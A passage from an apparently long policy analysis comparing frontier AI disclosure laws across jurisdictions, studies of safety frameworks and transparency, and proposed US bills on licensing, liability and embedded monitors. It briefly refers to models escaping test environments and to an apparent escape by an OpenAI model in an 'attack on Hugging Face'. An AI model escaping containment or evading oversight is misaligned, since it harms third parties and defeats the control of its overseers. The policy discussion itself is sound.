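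The United Kingdom has no law on general-purpose models either. Its 2023 white paper left AI to existing regulators, such as those for medicines and data protection, and said that rules should depend on what AI does in each application. In July 2024 a new government promised to seek suitable legislation for developers of the most powerful models. It never introduced a bill, and in December 2026 the government again ruled out a separate AI law, as Jin (2026) reported in *Britain Draws a Line on Its Own AI Law*. According to the article's headline, the government feared that a law would only cut off Britain's access to the most advanced AI.

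This fear has some basis, because the UK's AI Security Institute tests models before release with developers' consent, which they could withdraw. But OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra in the EU in September 2026, a month after the Commission gained the power to fine it.

### The G7 questionnaire

In 2023 the G7 countries agreed on the Hiroshima Process code, a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, opened a reporting framework for the code in February 2025. Any organisation that develops advanced AI can fill in the framework's questionnaire, and the OECD publishes the answers online.

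The questions fall into seven parts. The first four cover how an organisation identifies and evaluates risks, how it manages them and protects its systems, what it publishes about its models, and how it handles governance and incidents. The other three cover labelling AI-generated content, safety research, and benefits to society.

About 20 organisations answered in the first round, in April 2025. They included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, a Korean private school, and many large Japanese companies, such as Fujitsu, NEC and SoftBank. Meta and xAI did not take part.

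Most answers to the questionnaire describe procedures. A company might write that it tests models for dangerous capabilities before release and uses outside experts, with links to its safety framework and model reports. A reader can compare how companies organise this work, but not how dangerous their models are, because the OECD does not ask for a standard set of test results. It also does not check the answers, and there is no penalty for a vague or false one. The questionnaire adds little about a company such as OpenAI, which already publishes long system cards, but it is more informative about companies that no disclosure law covers.

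At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, some leading developers made voluntary commitments to share aggregated data on how people use AI and to improve testing in more languages. No summit that year created a binding duty to report. Summit declarations bind companies only if a government writes them into law, as California and New York did with the promises made at the 2024 Seoul summit.

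### The regimes compared

| | EU | California and New York | South Korea | China | Japan | UK | G7 and OECD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Models above 10^23 FLOP; heavier duties above 10^25 | Models above 10^26 FLOP; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Safety: 10^26 FLOP and two other tests. Labels: generative AI of any size | Generative AI services open to the public | All companies that develop or use AI | Nobody, under AI-specific law | Volunteers |
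| Public disclosure | Training-data summary; some safety summaries | Safety framework and model reports | Notices and labels | Filing number and labels | None | None | Questionnaire answers |
| Disclosure to government | Full framework and model report; technical file on request | Summaries of internal risk (California); registration (New York) | Results of safety work | Security assessment, data sources and test results | Cooperation on request | Voluntary testing | None |
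| Required risk assessment | Yes, above 10^25 FLOP | As the developer's own framework provides | Yes, for the largest systems | Yes, mainly of content and data | No | No | No |
| Incident reporting | 2 to 15 days | 15 days (California); 72 hours (New York) | No set deadline in the Act | Under general cybersecurity rules | None | None specific to AI | Describes procedures only |
| Sanction | Up to 3% of turnover; removal from the market | Up to $1 million; $3 million for repeat violations in New York | Up to about $20,000; orders to comply or suspend | No launch without filing; suspension; fines under other laws | Advice and publicity | None | None |

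### What one developer must do differently

If an American company with $40 billion in revenue trained a chatbot model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and wanted to offer it worldwide, its hardest paperwork would be for the EU. California and New York would require shorter documents, but the company would have to publish them.

In South Korea, a developer sends the ministry the results of its safety work, appoints a representative if it has no office there, and adds notices and labels to the product. It can launch in Japan and the UK without filing anything under an AI law, though it would be wise to answer officials' questions. Launching in China would require a separate project, with a local filing and tests of political content. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their chatbots in mainland China.

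One risk assessment can support most of these documents. The company could write the EU model report first, cut it down for publication in California and New York, translate the relevant parts for Korea, and reuse its descriptions of procedures in the OECD questionnaire. OpenAI already uses one framework for both California and the EU. Reusing material avoids work that doesn't improve safety, such as describing the same hacking test four times.

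Starting with the shortest document would not work, because the assessments cover different risks. The hospital ransom scenario, for example, belongs in the EU assessment and arguably in the Korean one, because it threatens lives, but probably not in the American ones. A company that assessed only what California requires would have to run more tests for Europe.

Korean law leaves some doubt about whether companies can reuse existing reports. For high-impact AI, Article 34 accepts equivalent measures that the government has recognised by decree. Article 32, which covers the largest models, has no such clause, so the ministry could require its own format. That would gain little, since the company would only rearrange the same findings.

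A company that meets its own country's rules may still fall short of another's. A Korean company with a model trained on 3 × 10^25 FLOP has no duties under Article 32 of Korea's law, but if it offers the model in the EU, it must carry out the full assessment of systemic risk. Lee and Nam (2026) report in *EU AI Act Enforcement Begins in Earnest* that when the EU's enforcement powers began in August 2026, people in the Korean industry expected little extra effect on Korea because it already had its own law.

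Reusing text carries a legal risk that developers may overlook. The OECD cannot punish a false answer, but California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies wherever a frontier developer publishes them. If a company tells the OECD that outside experts test every model for weapons risks, and its report to the AI Office shows that they skipped one, California's Attorney General could use the OECD answer against it. The Attorney General would have difficulty obtaining the European report, however, because it is confidential.

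## Whether disclosure changes conduct, and the case for binding limits

Disclosure rules reduce danger only if a developer produces useful information, someone able to act on it reads it, and the developer changes course as a result. Studies of AI developers have found failures at some of these steps, but none measures whether models have become safer. Older disclosure rules on pollution, restaurants and food have had mixed results. Three proposals in the US Congress would go further and let the government block dangerous models, but none is law.

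### How a published test score could protect a hospital

In the earlier hacking example, a model solved 46% of a set of challenges, and a criminal gang could use it to break into hospital networks. Suppose the developer has to publish that score. A hospital manager who reads it can tighten the hospital's own security but can't delay the release. The developer's customers could leave, but many would want the model more, because skill at finding software flaws is useful to programmers. Journalists could embarrass the developer, and investors could worry about lawsuits. The developer has a commercial reason to restrict the model only if this pressure would cost it more than the sales it would lose by doing so.

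Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, describe three ways such a rule can fail. They write about training data, but the same problems affect safety reports:

- **Specification gap:** the law requires the wrong information for its purpose, as when a publisher cannot tell from a training-data summary whether a developer used its articles.
- **Enforcement gap:** nobody makes sure that developers publish the information or that it is true.
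- **Impact gap:** the information is accurate, but nobody behaves differently because of it.

Weak enforcement can make it cheaper for a developer to withhold information than to disclose it. Shen and colleagues expect California to enforce its training-data law through the Unfair Competition Law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. An honest disclosure can help copyright owners sue. Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion, which equals the maximum penalty for 600,000 violations.

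Reports on internal models are especially hard to check. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) points out that a developer could understate the risks of these models if no outsider can verify its account of their abilities, uses and safeguards.

Few members of the public will read a model report. Shen and colleagues therefore recommend writing disclosures for journalists, academics and nonprofits, who can explain them to others. Watchdog groups such as the Midas Project already read frontier AI disclosures, but they can only complain and hope that officials act.

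### What companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies on 100 indicators of what they tell the public about the resources used to build their main model, the model itself, and what happens after its release. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), scored 13 companies. Seven submitted reports on their own practices, and the researchers gathered the information for the other six.

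The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests whose results it reported, so readers cannot tell whether a model scored well partly because it had seen the questions.

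The rise in 2024 suggests that outsiders can get information by asking for it. The researchers had begun to request reports from the companies, which responded by publishing new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each.

The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret, because the researchers changed many of the indicators and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. The new companies cannot explain all of it, since six companies whose scores fell between the two editions lost an average of 15.5 points, with Mistral losing 37 and Meta 29. The stricter criteria probably account for some of that, but they don't explain why AI21 Labs stopped disclosing its training compute and energy use, which it had disclosed in 2024. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* attributes the scores mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency.

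Companies that had signed the EU's Code of Practice scored slightly higher than the rest, but more open companies may have been more willing to sign. The 2025 scores also predate SB 53 and the European Commission's power to fine developers, so they don't measure the laws' effects. The sharp rise in training-data summaries during 2026 is better evidence that the rules make developers publish more, even if many are poor.

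### What safety frameworks promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined what twelve companies had committed to do, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company got 0% on a criterion if its framework did not mention the subject and 100% if it met the highest standard. Firm commitments ("we will") scored higher than tentative ones ("we may"). One researcher scored each criterion, and two others reviewed all the scores.

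Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The researchers also calculated a best-in-class score, which a company would get if it copied its competitors' strongest commitment on every criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median | Best in class |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 28% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
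| Internal governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 51% |

Every company scored below 25% on defining acceptable risk in terms that outsiders could check. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%.

Two companies revised their frameworks while the study was under way, and both weakened some commitments without a clear explanation. In its February 2025 draft, xAI committed to outside testing of its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in some situations. In the August version, it dropped the testing commitment and wrote only that it "may notify" law enforcement. Google DeepMind had set one threshold at a model that substantially accelerated AI research, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate. In the next version, it removed the number and referred only to "historical rates." It also allowed itself to justify releasing a model on the grounds that the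 model added little risk beyond that from competitors' models.

These scores are low partly because the researchers chose a demanding standard. They also scored whether a commitment existed, not how good it was, so a company could do well with a danger threshold that was far too high. SaferAI, which produced the study, had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. SaferAI disclosed this and published its reasons for every score.

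A good framework also doesn't prove good conduct. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. Anthropic's score is for its voluntary policy, which the researchers considered more comprehensive than the document the company wrote for California, so its legal commitments might have scored lower.

### Before and after SB 53

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) is the closest thing to a before-and-after test of California's law. It traces 710 commitments through twelve revisions of safety frameworks by seven companies. Three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. That figure excludes 173 new commitments, 57 of them from a single revision by Meta. Including all 173 lowers the share to just under half.

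For the eight revisions that companies explained, Zhu checked whether the explanation covered each change. The explanations omitted 30% of the changes and gave only the general subject of another 34%, for instance that safeguard requirements had become less prescriptive. Companies failed to clearly announce 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one.

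Companies did not become more open after SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. They failed to clearly announce 60% of changes in the three earlier revisions and 67% in the five later ones. This is weak evidence about the law because there are only eight revisions, and one of the later ones is by the Korean company Naver, which SB 53 probably does not cover. SB 53 also does not require companies to list every changed commitment, so a company could obey the law and still score badly on this measure.

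Another weakness is that Zhu used Claude models for much of the coding, and no second person independently checked the results. The models often disagreed with Zhu on whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part. They agreed with Zhu much more closely on whether most changes weakened commitments.

Zhu proposes that the law require a list of every material change and its direction. This would take little extra work, since Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies of most of its revisions, though not of its largest. Intermediaries could then spend their time judging the changes instead of looking for them.

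None of these three studies measures safety. A company could disclose more, promise more and announce every revision, yet release a more dangerous model, or it could weaken its published promises while improving its safeguards. To test whether the laws make models safer, researchers would need to know how often models escape from test environments or help with real attacks, before and after the laws took effect. They would also need to compare developers the laws cover with developers they don't. Even good data might not isolate the effect of a law, because only five to ten companies are subject to the heavier American duties and their models change quickly.

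SB 53 may also have had little conduct to change at first. Jessica Ji, an analyst at CSET, told Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025) that the companies it covers were "basically already doing these things". On that view, the law's main benefit would be to stop them from quietly dropping those practices later.

### Pollution, restaurants and food labels

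The US Toxics Release Inventory is probably the most encouraging precedent. Since the late 1980s, factories have had to report how much of each listed chemical they release, and the government publishes the figures. Hamilton's *Pollution as News* (1995) found that companies that reported releases lost an average of $4.1 million in stock value on the day the first figures came out. Reported releases fell by about 45% between 1988 and 1995, according to Fung and O'Rourke's *Reinventing Environmental Regulation from the Grassroots Up* (2000).

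Other environmental rules probably contributed to that fall, and the factories reported the figures themselves. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (de Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the reports with readings from government air monitors, which did not always show the large drops that companies had reported.

The evidence that restaurant hygiene grades reduce illness is weaker than it once seemed. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a letter grade from their latest inspection. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), found that the grades cut hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader re-examined this result with better data in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019) and found that the evidence did not support it. A huge salmonella outbreak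 had hit Southern California before the grades began, and neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading showed the same apparent improvement.

Food labels can be inaccurate when regulators don't check them. Shen and colleagues report that in 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of sampled products misstated their vitamin A and C content. Officials later stopped random sampling, and from 1998 to 2008 the agency won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Labelling rules can also backfire. After companies were required to declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it, because a company is less likely to be punished for declaring too much than too little.

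The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that mandated disclosure usually fails because most people neither understand the large amount of information they receive nor find it useful. Borrowers taking out US federal home loans can face 50 different forms. Archon Fung and colleagues studied 18 disclosure policies and found that many did not work. The effective ones gave people information that changed their decisions, which in turn gave companies a reason to change.

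| What helps | Chemical releases | Restaurant grades | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A common measure | Pounds of each chemical | One letter | Each developer largely picks its own tests |
| Readers who can respond | Neighbours can campaign, investors can sell | Diners can eat elsewhere | Likely victims are often not customers |
| Independent measurement | Some, from air monitors | Inspectors set the grade | Little without access to the model |
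| Information that is easy to notice | Newspapers can rank polluters | On display at the restaurant | Long technical documents |

Frontier AI compares badly on all four, though legislators could improve some of them. For instance, if developers had to keep logs of near misses, they could also publish yearly totals. Like the chemical figures, these totals would measure events in the world, and journalists could use them to compare companies. Somebody independent would have to check the numbers.

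### Why governments might start with disclosure

Governor Newsom made the best-known case for caution when he vetoed SB 1047. In the message quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, he agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe, but he objected to a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". Officials cannot set a sensible limit without knowing what models can do, and developers have most of that knowledge. Disclosure gives officials some of it before they commit to a limit.

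The science is also immature. A company that copied the best practices of all its competitors would still score only 28% on analysing risks and setting limits. A legislature that required one of today's methods might choose a bad one and be stuck with it.

Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification of AI, makes a similar point about speed. Capitol Releases quotes him as saying that "trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work." He prefers a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes.

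Disclosure laws with compute thresholds also go out of date, which weakens the argument that AI changes too fast for binding limits. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation notes in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that Congress can take years to update a law even when most people agree it should. The group wants an agency with power to set safety standards and hold companies to them. An agency could revise a limit much faster than Congress, so the pace of AI is a better reason to let an agency set the details than to have no limits.

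Starting with disclosure makes sense only if someone later decides what the evidence means. Neither California nor New York has set a date for that decision or said what findings would justify stricter rules. Much of the most useful evidence, such as California's summaries of internal risks, is confidential, so outsiders cannot easily press for a decision.

### Why binding limits might work better

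Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) criticises SB 53 for asking companies to describe what they do "rather than prove that what they are doing actually works". It adds that the law's approach would not have prevented Chernobyl. The criticism is fair, but nobody can currently prove that a frontier model is safe.

Competition provides a better argument for binding limits. Stelling and colleagues found several frameworks that tied a company's standards to those of its rivals. Anthropic's policy at the time allowed it to lower its required safeguards if a competitor was already creating the same risk without equivalent safeguards. This is understandable, because a company that holds back alone loses business and may not make the world much safer. But if every company reasons this way, one careless developer can lower the standard for all of them. Publishing the frameworks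 makes this visible, but a common legal minimum could prevent it.

Legislators can act before there is a good method of measuring overall risk. The best-in-class score was 75% for internal governance and 74% for the security measures that protect models from theft, two areas where developers can borrow from older industries. The typical company scores far lower, which suggests that the main obstacle is adoption rather than knowledge. A law could require every large developer to have a risk officer, an internal audit team and a minimum level of security.

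It could also require developers to run hacking tests on networks with no route to the internet. An inspector could check compliance without estimating the probability of a catastrophe, and the rule would have dealt with the attack on Hugging Face more directly than any report. Such rules have drawbacks, because some research needs internet access and a company can meet a checklist while neglecting a danger that isn't on it. On present evidence, though, binding minimum standards for security, containment and governance look justified, while a numerical limit on total risk would still depend too heavily on guesswork.

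### Approval before release

Under a licensing system, a developer could not release a model until an official approved it. Unlike a fine, this would stop a dangerous release before anyone got hurt. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a step in this direction, a bill that would require developers above a compute threshold to submit models to the US Department of Energy for testing before releasing them (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*).

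*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026), a commentary on a policy blueprint, warns that to run a release gate, the government's testing centre would need enough staff and tools to keep pace with every frontier release. It also suggests that because there are only about five frontier laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a new industry of private assessors.

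Approval has two other problems. A weak test could give customers false confidence in a model the government had cleared. And a check just before release comes too late for dangers that arise during development, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

### Making developers pay for harm

Liability requires a developer to compensate the people its models harm. It could work even if officials don't know which safeguards are best, because the developer would have a reason to find out. In the hospital example, the developer's first estimate implied that safeguards would prevent €32.4 million of damage a year. If the developer had to pay for all the damage, safeguards would be worth buying at any price below that. Without liability, the developer pays for the safeguards while the hospitals get most of the benefit.

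The calculation holds only if the hospitals can win in court, where they would have to show that the gang used this model and could not have succeeded without it. The incentive also stops growing once damages would bankrupt the company, since a company worth €50 billion cannot pay for a €500 billion catastrophe. Compulsory insurance would help with moderate losses, but probably not with the largest.

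Disclosure can strengthen liability. If a developer has published a score of 46%, it can hardly claim in court that it didn't know of the danger. For the same reason, liability gives developers an incentive to test less or write less down, so disclosure and liability work best together when the law also requires the tests.

American legislators have mostly moved away from liability. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that state bills after SB 1047 focused more on transparency, partly because of the controversy over that bill. The Institute for Security and Technology calls liability the hardest part of the blueprint to define. The blueprint states it as a single principle and leaves others to write a workable legal standard.

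### Three proposals in Congress

The FRONTIER Act is the most developed of the current federal proposals. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would require model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, also describes a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and a public register of developers.

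The July text would also let the government suspend a model's development or deployment in some circumstances, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill. California and New York have no such power. Much of the law's force would depend on a new under secretary of commerce. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* objects that the Secretary of Commerce could appoint this person without Senate confirmation.

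Transformer (December 2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compares a revised version by Trahan with two newer proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ mainly in what they would add:

- **FRONTIER Act (revised):** no binding federal safety standards, so developers would have more oversight but still no common minimum.
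- **MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff:** government approval before a developer could release an advanced model.
- **SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft:** government evaluators inside AI companies, liability for models' unintended actions against third parties, and a power to require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

These bills would work differently in the hospital and Hugging Face cases. Under the MONITOR Act, officials could refuse to approve the model that scored 46%, or demand safeguards first, but approval before release would not have stopped OpenAI's test. The SAFE AI Act is much better suited to that attack, because evaluators inside OpenAI might have noticed the escape and Hugging Face could have claimed its losses. It would probably do less for the hospitals, since a model that attacks them at a gang's direction is doing what the gang intended. The FRONTIER Act would let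 officials intervene in either case, but without fixed standards they would have to decide each time what counts as too dangerous.

Schiff wrote in September that putting "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies was one of the most promising ideas, and that Congress should require this of every company (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). Such monitors could see logs and internal messages that no published report contains. They would need protection from the companies they worked in, and regular rotation to keep them from becoming too friendly with those companies.

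Even the strongest of these proposals would take time. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start up to 18 months after it became law, and developers could release several generations of models in that time. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the FRONTIER Act as still in committee in September. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.
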